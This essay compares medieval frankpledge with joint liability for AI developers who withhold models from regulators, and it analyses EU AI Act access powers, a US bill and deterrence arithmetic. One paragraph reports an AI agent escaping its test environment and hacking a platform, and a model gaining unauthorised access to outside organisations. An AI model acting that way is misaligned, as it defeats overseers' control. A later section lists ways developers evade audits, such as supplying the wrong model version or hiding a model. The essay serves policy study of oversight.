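# Joint liability among AI developers for a member's failure to produce a model for audit: the frankpledge model

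## Frankpledge and the idea of applying it to AI developers

Frankpledge was a compulsory system in medieval England under which ordinary men were sureties for one another. A surety is a person or firm that promises another will meet an obligation and pays if they don't. Most males aged twelve and over belonged to a tithing, a group of nominally ten men led by a chief pledge. When a court accused a member of a crime, the tithing had to bring him in, and the other members owed the king a fine if he did not appear. Godfrey, in *Frankpledge*, writes that the system developed in late Anglo-Saxon times, was in full operation after the Norman Conquest of 1066 and finally fell out of use under the Tudors. Historians disagree about its origins because the writers who traced it back before the Conquest lived in the twelfth century and may have mistaken an older, looser custom for the system they knew.

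A similar rule could apply to AI developers. A regulator or outside auditor needs a developer's cooperation to examine a trained AI model, and a developer whose model is dangerous or unlawful has a reason to withhold it. The obvious remedy is to fine that developer. A frankpledge rule would instead make a whole group of developers pay when one of them withholds a model, in the hope that the others would make it comply. It is uncertain whether this would deter evasion better than fining the evader alone, especially because AI developers compete and cannot see inside one another's firms.

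In a hypothetical case, a country has five large AI developers, A to E, and its regulator serves A with a summons, a legally binding demand for access to one named model. To produce the model, A must give the access demanded in full, on time and to the right system. A fails to produce the model by the deadline and has no valid excuse, which makes it the evader. Under individual liability, the regulator penalises only A. Under a frankpledge rule, A's peers, B, C, D and E, must also pay, though none of them owned the model and perhaps none knew that A was withholding it.

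### Three forms of group fine

A group fine is any penalty that falls on peers as well as on the evader, and its effect depends a good deal on who pays what. Suppose each of the five firms has a yearly turnover of $40bn, and the law caps the fine a regulator can charge any single firm at 3% of turnover, or $1.2bn.

Members share a divided fine. If the regulator sets it at $1.2bn and splits it equally among the five firms, each pays $240m, a fifth of what A would have paid alone. If the regulator instead charges every member the full fine, each pays $1.2bn and the total is $6bn. Under residual liability, the regulator collects from A first, and the other members pay only what A cannot. If A can pay only $500m, the other four owe the remaining $700m between them.

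| Rule | A pays | Each peer pays | Regulator collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual liability | $1.2bn | nothing | $1.2bn |
| Divided equally | $240m | $240m | $1.2bn |
| Charged in full to each | $1.2bn | $1.2bn | $6bn |
| Residual, A can pay | $1.2bn | nothing | $1.2bn |
| Residual, A has only $500m | $500m | $175m | $1.2bn |

Joint and several liability for harm is easy to confuse with a group fine, because under both, one party may have to pay for others. When several wrongdoers cause one injury, the victim can recover the whole loss from any of them, and whoever pays can usually claim a contribution from the others. The victim can recover the loss only once. A group fine for failing to produce a model requires no injury or victim, and the other members owe it because they belong to the group.

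Alongside frankpledge, medieval England had a harsh rule similar to joint and several liability. If the people of a hundred, a subdivision of a county, neglected their policing duties, a person robbed there could sue two or three wealthy inhabitants of his choice for everything he had lost. Until a statute of Elizabeth I's reign, those inhabitants could not recover any of the money from their neighbours. The damages compensated the victim, whereas a tithing paid its fine to the king, or to a lord who held the king's rights, because a man had not come to court.

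### How a tithing worked

According to the thirteenth-century treatise known as Bracton, every male aged twelve or over, free or serf, had to belong to a tithing, subject to a long list of exceptions. The township, the organised body of a village's inhabitants, had to make sure they enrolled. When an accused man failed to appear, the justices fined his tithing or, if he should have been in one but was not, the township for letting him live there unenrolled. A lord answered for the members of his own household, whom lawyers called his mainpast because they ate his bread.

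A London rule of 1231, translated in ORB's *Requirement to be in frankpledge*, allowed newcomers to stay in the city with the benefit of its laws for no more than three nights unless they found two guarantors. In the countryside, members seldom had much choice about who else was in their tithing. The lord or his steward placed unfree men in tithings, and the men could not refuse. Occasionally a chief pledge paid his lord a few pence to have a man removed, presumably because the man was a risk to the others.

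The arrangements varied by region. Over much of England a tithing was a personal group of ten or a dozen men, while in the far south and parts of the west a whole village often formed one tithing. The men of Shropshire asserted that their county had none. Gloucestershire changed from a mixture of the two types to personal groups between 1221 and 1248. Summerson (1996), in *Maitland and the Criminal Law in the Age of Bracton*, attributes the change to population growth, which left villages with too many men for all of them to watch one another. Peer monitoring had a size limit even among farmers who worked the same open fields.

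The chief pledge, also called the tithingman or headborough, presided over the group, had some authority over its members, and spoke for it at the view of frankpledge. This was a specially full session of the hundred court, which the sheriff held twice a year to check that every man who ought to be in a tithing was in one. Henry II's Assize of Clarendon of 1166 forbade lords to stop the sheriff from entering their land or castles to view the frankpledges.

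The law required every member to attend the view, but usually only the chief pledges came, often with money that the court accepted in place of the other members' attendance. By the thirteenth century many lords, with or without a royal grant, held the view in their own courts, kept the profits and excluded the sheriff. In many places the head count had become a fee, and the same could happen to any periodic check on AI developers if the inspector can accept payment instead of inspecting.

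The central obligation was to produce the accused. An early statement of it appears in the laws of William I, as copied in *The Annals of Roger de Hoveden*. Every man who claimed to be free needed a surety who would produce him for trial. If he ran, the sureties had to pay the sum claimed and prove that they had taken no part in any fraud of his. Court rolls in *Judicial Records (1220-83)* show the duty in practice. In 1220 Hugh the Large of Walthamstow was accused of hiding stolen horses for a murderer. He denied the charge, and the judges committed him to his own village "to be produced on summons".

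An entry of 1221 shows what happened when a township failed to produce accused men. Agnes, a widow, accused one Thomas of killing her husband, and five other men as accessories. A jury found Thomas guilty and the court hanged him, but the other five did not appear. The justices penalised Spernal, the township where the five lived, three times. The first penalty was for the township's own initial failure to attend. The second came after it admitted that all five had stayed in the village after the killing and that nobody had arrested them. The third was imposed because the five had fled and were in the township's frankpledge. One of them was Michael, the reeve, whose position as the village's chief manager would have made him especially hard for his neighbours to arrest.

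The justices also took the fugitives' goods. Henry, the first of them, had none, and Michael's were worth fourteen shillings. Frankpledge addressed the problem that a poor man who fled left the crown almost nothing to take. The fine fell instead on the people who had stayed, and it could influence his conduct only through their hold on him or his feelings for them. Developer A, by contrast, would keep its offices, staff and customers after hiding a model, so the regulator can fine it directly. Fining B to E therefore needs a justification other than the offender being out of reach.

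Another difference is that nine villagers could seize the tenth, whereas four developers have no lawful way to enter a rival's data centre and take a model. They can only use peer pressure, which here means imposing losses on a member to change its conduct, for example by refusing to trade with it.

The rolls usually give one sum for the whole community to share, which makes these penalties closest to the divided form. At Houghton, near Dunstable, the township owed 100 shillings for an escape and divided it according to landholding. The prior of Dunstable owed 20 shillings of this, but he claimed exemption under a royal charter and refused to pay, so the rest of the village had to cover his share.

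### Reporting, concealment and the clearing oath

After the Assize of Clarendon the duty to produce a fellow member grew into a duty to report him. At the view the chief pledges often acted as a jury and presented (formally reported) everything that had gone wrong in their tithings. Communities could be fined for failing to report. The rolls of 1221 record that a drunken man named Simon of Coughton fell dead from his horse at Alcester. The justices suspected nobody and recorded an accident, but they penalised the township of Alcester for not reporting the death and the township of Coughton for burying him before an official had seen the body. Communities could also be punished for a false report. The people of Ling, with a jury, named the wrong man as a killer at a local officer's prompting, and the justices penalised them after the truth came out.

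Courts could detect when a community concealed a crime because they seldom relied on its report alone. Summerson describes how villages had to report the same violent death to the hundred court, the sheriff's half-yearly session, the monthly county court and quite possibly the eyre, the periodic visit of royal justices to a county. A coroner would also have held an inquest with men from the four nearest villages. The justices could then compare what the jurors told them with the coroners' and sheriffs' records. A regulator who wanted to fine developers B to E for concealing what they knew about A would need a similar second source to tell concealment from ignorance.

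Ignorance was a weak excuse in a village. When the justices investigated the death of Richard le Butiller of Acton, the jurors could describe how often he had beaten his wife Matilda, which houses she had gone to, and who had come back with her to threaten him. Summerson adds that relying on such knowledge left room for malice if the judges did not probe it.

A tithing whose member had escaped might clear itself by oath. The fullest account is in the *Leges Edwardi Confessoris*, a compilation that purports to record what English juries told William I about the law of Edward the Confessor, and which Hoveden also reproduces. The text calls the tithing a "frithborg" and lays out the following procedure:

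1. If one of the ten committed an offence, the other nine had to make him put it right.
2. If he fled, they had thirty-one days to find him. A man whom they found went before the king's justice and paid from his own property.
3. If they could not find him, their head man chose two of the best men of his own group. From each of the three nearest groups he took the head man and two more of the best men.
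4. With himself as the twelfth, he then swore that his group had no part in the offence or in the escape.
5. If he could not clear the group in this way, its members made good the loss, first from the fugitive's goods as far as those went and then from their own.
6. Last, the nine swore that they were in no way guilty and that if they ever could capture him, they would bring him to the justice or report where he was.

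Step 5 is a clear case of residual liability. Who swore the oath in step 3 matters as much. Only three of the twelve oath-takers came from the group under suspicion. The other nine came from neighbouring groups, close enough to know something of the matter but with no share in the payment. An oath by four developers to their own innocence would give a regulator much weaker evidence than the medieval rule required.

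The *Leges* are a poor guide to whether anyone followed this procedure. Riley, who translated Hoveden in 1853, marked several passages as probable later insertions, and historians have dismissed as fable a chapter that makes the head man a judge. The Spernal entry records flight, membership and the penalty, but no oath. The two texts in Hoveden also differ on what a group gained by proving its honesty. In the *Leges*, a successful oath appears to spare the group the payment, whereas under William's article the sureties paid the claim and also had to clear themselves of fraud. A modern statute would have to choose between these rules.

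Hoveden's text also describes a refundable fine, in its separate rules on murder. If nobody could find the killer within a month and a day, the village where the body lay owed forty-six marks, and the hundred paid whatever the village could not. The king's treasurer then kept the money under seal for a year and a day, and the payers got it back if the killer turned up within that time. The refund gives a group a reason to keep looking for the missing man after it has paid, which an ordinary fine does not. The idea would carry over easily to a model that a developer has failed to produce.

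### Who stood outside, and why

Women, the clergy, magnates, knights and their kinsmen did not have to be in a tithing. According to the treatise Bracton, freeholders and citizens with fixed property were also exempt, because a man's land was equivalent to a frankpledge. He could not take it with him, so the crown could seize it if he stayed away.

Much of the evidence fits. William's laws in Hoveden describe how a court dealt with a man of property who ignored its summonses. It took an ox after the second summons and another after the third. After the fourth, it settled the claim from his goods and added a penalty owed to the king. This procedure works only on someone with property to seize. Thomas, the killer at Spernal, had gone on farming his land openly after the murder, and the clerk noted that nobody had seized it because he was a villein, an unfree tenant. Nineteen of the fugitives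 in Gloucestershire's tithings in 1221 had no goods.

Property explains other exemptions less well. Knights' kinsmen were exempt because of their kinship, apparently regardless of what they owned. Clerks in Staffordshire sometimes explained a man's absence from frankpledge by his status as a free man, but in Norwich men who were free in every sense did belong to tithings. William's article required a surety of every man who claimed to be free, so the free man's exemption may have developed later. Women and clergy were exempt whatever their wealth, and the law held other people responsible for them. In a Gloucestershire case of 1221 that Summerson cites, a woman named Milisent set a fire and ran away, and the judges insisted that her husband, Ivo de Clifford, produce her in court. An eyewitness accused Thomas of Dean of a fatal shooting with a bow in 1218. When Thomas proved that he was a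 cleric, the royal court handed him to the bishop of Chichester, who had to hold him for trial. Property explains why freeholders and citizens were exempt, but most of the other exemptions fit a wider rule that a person could stay out of a tithing if the crown had somebody or something else to hold.

The largest AI developers are landed by that test. A firm with data centres, bank accounts and paying customers inside the country has plenty for a regulator to seize or suspend, so by medieval reasoning it would need no tithing. The landless developers are the start-up that has spent its investors' money, the foreign developer that sells over the internet with no local office, and the loose collective that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and then dissolves. A surety would be most useful for these developers, but no solvent firm would willingly stand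 surety for them. Medieval lords overcame the same reluctance by compulsion.

The fine cap blurs the distinction between landed and landless developers. A is landed, with $40bn of turnover, yet the regulator can fine it only $1.2bn. If A would gain $3bn by keeping the model from the auditor, the regulator cannot use A's wealth above the cap to make it comply, so A is effectively landless for the amount above $1.2bn. Ordinary residual liability would not help, since A can pay the $1.2bn and its peers would owe nothing. It would help only if a statute set a higher penalty, say $3bn, and treated the amount above the cap as money A could not pay. The peers would then owe the remaining $1.8bn, or $450m each.

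### How well it worked

The best test would be to check whether accused men in tithings appeared in court more often than accused men outside them, but this comparison cannot be made from the surviving rolls.

Summerson's recount of the Gloucestershire eyre of 1221 found about 363 violent deaths over nearly eighteen years. Jurors attributed 184 of them to unknown criminals. Of the suspects they could name, 137 were already outlaws or faced outlawry proceedings begun by the justices, in which the county court called a man at four successive sessions and outlawed him at the next. Another 25 had abjured the realm by taking sanctuary in a church, confessing and swearing to leave the country for good. Courts had hanged 27 killers. Of the 162 outlaws and exiles, 56 belonged to tithings and 25 to lords' households, so half had somebody answerable for them. Another 38 had nobody answerable for them,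 and the clerks recorded no status for about forty.

The figure of half does not show that frankpledge worked badly, even though 81 men with sureties fled, because nobody recorded whether the 27 hanged men had been in tithings. After a conviction it no longer mattered. If all 27 had sureties, then 27 of 108 men with sureties were hanged and none of the 38 outsiders were, which makes the system look valuable. If all 27 were outsiders, then none of the 81 men with sureties were hanged, against 27 of 65 outsiders (about 42%), which makes it look worse than useless. The figures also omit the accused who came to court and were acquitted, whom a fair count of appearances would have to include.

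Even a complete register would leave a selection problem. Men in tithings usually had a house and family nearby, unlike wandering strangers, so they might have stayed to face a charge even without a tithing.

The closest thing to a comparison group comes from the county's next recorded eyre, in 1248. The hundred of Berkeley had no tithings, and its 23 killings were the most of any hundred in Gloucestershire, nearly twice the second-highest total. Summerson cautiously reads this as a sign that tithings had some effect. But Berkeley is a single district, and the figure measures killings rather than whether the accused appeared. Weak administration might also explain both the lack of tithings and the violence. Across the county, the share of killings by unknown criminals fell from about half in 1221 to about a quarter in 1248, but the government had regularised night watches in 1233, so the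 fall cannot be credited to the reorganised tithings alone. The homicide rate hardly changed, at about twenty a year in both periods.

Historians also disagree about what should count as failure. F. W. Maitland, the Victorian legal historian whose work Summerson reassesses, thought the 1221 session a wretched failure as a way of bringing accused people to trial. Summerson replies that outlawry achieved something, since the community had named the culprit, the crown had taken his goods, and anyone could arrest him on sight. When Roger le Vacher, whom a Norfolk court had outlawed long before, reappeared at Happisburgh, a prior's bailiff beheaded him. Summerson's defence is fair for a system whose main aim was to keep dangerous men away from the village, but it applies poorly to audits. The modern counterpart of outlawry is a ban from the market. Banning A's products would not help the auditor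 learn about the model, and A could still use it in private or move it abroad.

The duties that went with collective responsibility could be dangerous as well as expensive. When bandits attacked a smith's house at Westbury in Gloucestershire, they killed one of the neighbours who answered the alarm and wounded another. Officials also abused these duties. When a criminal took sanctuary in the church at Fosdike, the villagers had to guard it until a coroner arrived. The coroner refused to come for less than a mark, and they stood watch for forty days. In its 1217 version of Magna Carta, Henry III's government tried to limit what sheriffs could demand at the view of frankpledge, a sign of how far sheriffs had come to treat it as a source of income.

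### Why it declined

Frankpledge declined in the fourteenth century, though it lasted in some places into the fifteenth and, by Godfrey's account, did not lapse until the Tudors. The way it was administered had already weakened it, because once lords owned the view and took money for absent men, a tithing could satisfy the court without assembling. People were also moving around more, and the Black Death of 1348–49 made the problem worse. Ten men who expected to plough beside each other for life could answer for one another, but this became much harder when a member could leave for better wages in the next county.

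Meanwhile, an ordinance of 1252 had put one or two constables in every township, and in time constables under the justices of the peace took over most of the chief pledges' work. Musson remarks in *Sub-Keepers and Constables* that historians have long portrayed medieval peacekeeping as a grand centralised design. The many views run by private lords do not fit that portrayal well, or the idea that a strong state simply replaced a weak one.

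Keller finds in *A Study of Legal Process in Medieval England* that courts relied less on tithings to catch fugitives as bail and other procedures improved. Under bail, the accused put up security that he would lose if he failed to appear, which gave him a reason not to flee, so the court no longer needed the nine neighbours a steward had chosen for him. This change bears most directly on AI audits, because a regulator who can make developer A lodge a large deposit before any summons has much the same substitute for joint liability. The case for charging B, C, D and E is then strongest where A would gain more by hiding the model than it would lose by forfeiting the largest deposit the law allows.

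## What an AI audit summons demands and how a developer can fail to answer it

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can issue a decision ordering a developer to give inspectors access to a model. This is the closest equivalent now in force to the summons served on developer A. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office and has had the power to compel developers since 2 August 2026. It normally asks for documents before it seeks access to the model.

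### From a request for documents to a fine

Under Article 91 of the Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says these include technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports. A developer can be fined for not answering or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. But even a complete and accurate answer gives the regulator only the developer's own description of the model.

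*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, covers access to the model itself. After consulting a board of member states' representatives, the AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds. It may check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to matter across the whole Union, particularly after the Act's scientific panel of independent experts has raised a formal alert. The office can investigate systemic risks without a failed request for documents. Before either kind of evaluation, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards.

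The Commission then requests access. The request must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. It concerns a particular model, so the Commission must already know that the model exists.

A medieval village produced a man by bringing him to court, and he was either there or not. A developer can produce a model to many different degrees, which the Commission addressed in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the detailed rules it adopted in July. They name several forms of access that a decision may demand:

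- An application programming interface (API) is a connection through which software sends the model inputs and receives its outputs. It lets inspectors test how the model behaves.
- Internal access goes beyond what customers get and can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach.
- Source code shows how the developer's software works, and model weights let inspectors study the trained model directly.
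- Access to the hosting infrastructure, the computers on which the model runs, can help inspectors establish what the developer is actually operating.
- Inspectors may also need to examine and change the state of the system while they interact with it.

The access must suit the purpose of each evaluation, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions. The Commission can set minimum levels of speed and capacity, since inspectors who need to run thousands of tests could do little with a connection that allowed a few dozen a day. The developer must not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record the inspectors' activity, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it.

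Each decision has its own time limit for giving access, and the developer must comply within it and without undue delay. Before the limit expires, the developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. If the Commission appoints outside experts to do the testing, the developer can object that they are not independent. The Commission must check, among other things, whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous twelve months.

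The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. A refusal to give access would probably not be enough by itself, because the urgency must come from the risk of damage.

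A fine takes longer because the Commission must first open proceedings, send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if a developer intentionally or negligently fails to give access for an evaluation. Article 101 has no lower tier, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for denying access or ignoring a request for information. Christoph's rate would reduce developer A's cap from $1.2bn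 to $400m.

The Commission cannot normally impose a fine more than five years after the conduct, but for a continuing failure the five years begin only when the failure ends. Each formal step in the investigation, including a request for access, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. A developer therefore gains little by waiting, though it might benefit from the lack of a daily penalty. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up for as long as a firm disobeys, but it sets no rate for them and expressly empowers the Commission only to impose fines. The Commission does consider the failure's duration when setting the size of a fine.

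### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were harder to answer than the title suggested. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he had seen the office's earlier, cooperative approach first-hand. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

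Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office more specific questions to ask. An OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

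Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not name the companies in her speech, so the link to the two incidents comes from Euronews's reporting. It is also unclear whether these requests were separate from the August round, which by her account went to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

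All of this falls under Article 91. As of early December 2026, no decision ordering access to a model under Article 92 appears to be public. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. But nobody outside the Commission has yet seen how much access it would demand, how long a developer would get, or what the office would accept as full compliance. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as smaller still.

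The two incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that is not yet on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that it does not, because the Act's research exemption covers testing. But Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The implementing rules give this reading some support, since an interim measure that prevents a model from being made available makes most sense for a model that is not available yet. But such rules can only fill in the Act's details, not widen it, so they would not settle the matter in court.

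If the exemption is as wide as the lawyers say, developer A could use a powerful model internally for years and lawfully decline to show it to the Commission. A would not be evading the audit, so there would be no basis for fining it or anyone else. If the exemption stops where a test begins to affect outsiders, as both of these tests did, the Commission could demand the model that caused the trouble even if no customer had ever used it.

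### Audit access in the United States

The American proposal closest to the EU's rules is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its system of outside assessment would cover catastrophic risks from a developer's own use of its models as well as from models it releases. The bill has sponsors from both parties, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte. As of September, LegiScan's page on the bill showed only its introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. Developers have no duty to provide access under the bill unless Congress passes it.

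The bill would create two levels of inspection for developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer has had more than $50m in revenue and spent at least $1bn on AI development over the previous three years. Each year it would have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it was following its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough, and to report at least every six months.

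Both kinds of inspector would be entitled to timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The developer could impose security precautions, such as requiring an annual auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking. For the licensed organisations, the precautions would have to be narrowly tailored to protect confidential business information, and the assessment report would have to describe any material limit on access.

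Under the EU's procedure, the Commission chooses the model, the time and the inspectors. The American bill would instead have the developer choose and pay its inspector. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and an annual auditor's pay could not depend on the findings. The government would mostly see the inspectors' reports. However, a senior Commerce Department official could require an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, including after a serious incident, and this power is the part of the bill most like a summons. The routine audits are more like the view of frankpledge, which was held on schedule whether or not anyone had accused a member. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act also provides for annual outside audits.

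Under the bill, a developer that denied access would owe up to $1m per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. At the maximum rate, a single continuing violation would take 1,200 days, or more than three years, to cost developer A the $1.2bn that the Commission could impose in one decision. But the total would have no cap and would keep growing for as long as A denied access, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction ordering A to comply. Whether either penalty is large enough to deter evasion depends on what A stands to gain.

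| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who demands access | The European Commission | An auditor or licensed organisation that the developer retains |
| When | When documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Annual audits, continuing assessment of the largest developers, and extra assessments on demand |
| Models used only inside the firm | Disputed | Covered |
| Maximum penalty for denying access | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation, with each day separate |
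| Status | In force, with no known access decision | In committee as of September 2026 |

### Six ways of failing to produce a model

A regulator can punish a failure to produce a model only if it knows about the failure. Sometimes the developer's reply makes the failure obvious, and sometimes the regulator may believe it has seen everything it asked for. There are at least six kinds of failure.

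| Failure | What developer A does | Does the regulator know? |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Declines to give access | Yes |
| Delay | Misses the deadline but promises access later | It knows that A is late, though perhaps not why |
| Inadequate access | Gives less than the decision demanded | Only if inspectors notice what is missing |
| Wrong version | Gives access to a different version of the named model | Often not |
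| Undisclosed system | Never reveals that the model exists | No |
| Removal to another jurisdiction | Puts the model or its owner beyond the regulator's reach | Usually, if it had already served a summons |

An open refusal is the easiest failure for the regulator to deal with, because both sides agree about what happened and dispute only the law. If A sincerely believes that the research exemption protects its model, refusing openly is an honest way to get a court to decide. If A loses, the Commission can impose a larger fine for a longer refusal.

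Delay is harder to judge. Setting up secure access to a large model takes work, and the EU's rules allow a developer to ask for extensions and to object to an expert. A developer with something to hide can make the same requests as one with an ordinary engineering problem. The regulator can see that the deadline has passed, but it may need technical knowledge of A's systems to tell whether the excuse is true. Delay can also defeat an inspection without becoming a refusal. If A replaces the model every few months, an inspector who arrives half a year late will examine a model that A no longer uses.

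A developer may connect inspectors to the right model but give them too little access to do their job. They might have the API when they need the weights, or a connection too slow for the planned tests. These gaps are easy to spot if the Commission's decision sets minimum technical requirements, which is a good reason to include them. Other gaps are harder to spot. The power to demand everything that employees can access gives inspectors a useful standard, but they can apply it only if they know what employees can access. The American bill's requirement that inspectors report material limits on their access has the same weakness, since they can report only the limits they find.

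Michael the reeve could not have sent another man to court in his place, because his neighbours knew his face. Models are harder to identify, because a developer may keep many versions of one model under similar names, with different safeguards or later training. Inspecting a version that behaves well reveals little about another that customers or staff are using. Some developers will supply the wrong version by mistake. Outsiders can find it hard to obtain even basic facts about versions. KIberblick notes that the Commission would not comment on which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. Article 101 penalises a failure to give access to "the" model concerned, so providing the wrong one should count, but the Commission would have to discover the substitution and show that the developer was at least negligent.

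No summons names an undisclosed system, so its developer has not technically failed to answer one. Medieval law dealt with a similar problem by making enrolment in a tithing a separate duty. An AI regulator would also need a rule requiring developers to declare all their models, with a penalty for leaving one out.

Existing and proposed rules only partly address the problem of hidden models. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer what models it has and fine it for a misleading answer, but the Commission must first think to ask. The American bill would require large developers to register, but the registration statement covers the firm's identity, offices, owners and contacts and does not include a list of models. Developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but this would expose a hidden model only if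 the developer reported honestly. Employees are the most likely independent source of information about hidden models, which makes the AI Office's whistleblower channel more important than it may look. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier labs, which would create another independent source. The paper also notes that developers still partly define what counts as a "frontier" model, which gives them some influence over what they have to declare.

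A developer can move a model to another jurisdiction before or after a summons. If A has already received one, the regulator knows it doesn't have the model, and the difficulty is enforcement. If A moves the model earlier, the case may look the same as an undisclosed system. A villager who fled to the next county was no longer at home, but a developer can send a copy of the weights abroad and keep the original, so a regulator that hears the model has gone cannot easily confirm it.

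Moving the computers does not by itself free A from its EU obligations. The Commission addresses its demand to the provider, which must give access wherever the model runs, and the fine is based on worldwide turnover. Transferring the model to another company is a harder problem, because the new owner may have no business in the EU. The American bill addresses such transfers in its section on emergency orders, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and would normally cover modified versions of the model. But the clauses on access for inspectors name only the developer. Using the broader wording in both places would help a law prevent evasion.

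### When a government stands between the developer and the inspector

A developer may also fail to produce a model because its own government objects. This seems to have happened to the UK's AI Security Institute in September 2026. The British government set up the institute in 2023, and leading developers had voluntarily let it test their models before release. There was therefore no summons, and nobody broke the law. The episode still shows how hard it can be to find out why an inspector has not received a model.

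Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. The institute did not get to test the model before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Early coverage treated this as the company's choice. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

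Two weeks later the explanation changed. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had written in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access, but it declined to comment to Politico.

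It is still uncertain whether the request caused the September exclusion. The launch came more than three weeks before Politico's story, and Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, states more firmly that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict access. He also reports, citing The Telegraph, that the administration reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Within six weeks, outsiders had reason to attribute the same missing model first to a company's refusal and then to government pressure.

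A company can, at least formally, decline a request, but it has much less choice about an order like the one the US government had issued in June. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's newest models, even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not easily tell which customers it was allowed to serve, so it suspended access for all of them. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Mythos was back online on a limited basis by the end of the month, after the Commerce Secretary cited progress in Anthropic's work with the government.

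If the Commission had demanded access to one of those models under Article 92 while the directive was in force, its inspectors would presumably have been foreign nationals whom Anthropic was forbidden to admit. Anthropic would have had to disobey either the US government or the Commission. The wording of Article 101 does not clearly protect a developer in that position, because the developer would be withholding the model knowingly, even though it could not lawfully hand it over. Any rule that also fined developer A's peers would have to specify whether such an order excuses A and also B, C, D and E, who would have even less power than A to get the order lifted.

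## What a fine on the evader alone can and cannot deter

If a regulator could stop A from evading by fining A alone, it would have no reason to involve B, C, D and E. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave economists their standard way of predicting whether a penalty is large enough. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better by it than by using their time and money in other ways. For a firm that cares only about its average gains and losses, this means that it evades when

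b > p × F

where b is the firm's gain from evading, p is the chance that the regulator penalises it, and F is the fine.

Suppose A openly refuses to produce its model. The regulator will almost certainly notice, so p is close to 1 and A expects to pay the full $1.2bn fine. It gains $3bn by refusing, so it refuses and comes out $1.8bn ahead. If A instead hides the model's existence, and the regulator has a one in ten chance of finding out, the expected fine is only $120m, so A would hide a model even for a gain of $150m.

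### Why the fine falls short

When A refuses openly, the cap on the fine limits deterrence. Hiring more inspectors would not help, because p is already 1. Legislators would have to raise the cap above 7.5% of A's turnover or add another kind of penalty.

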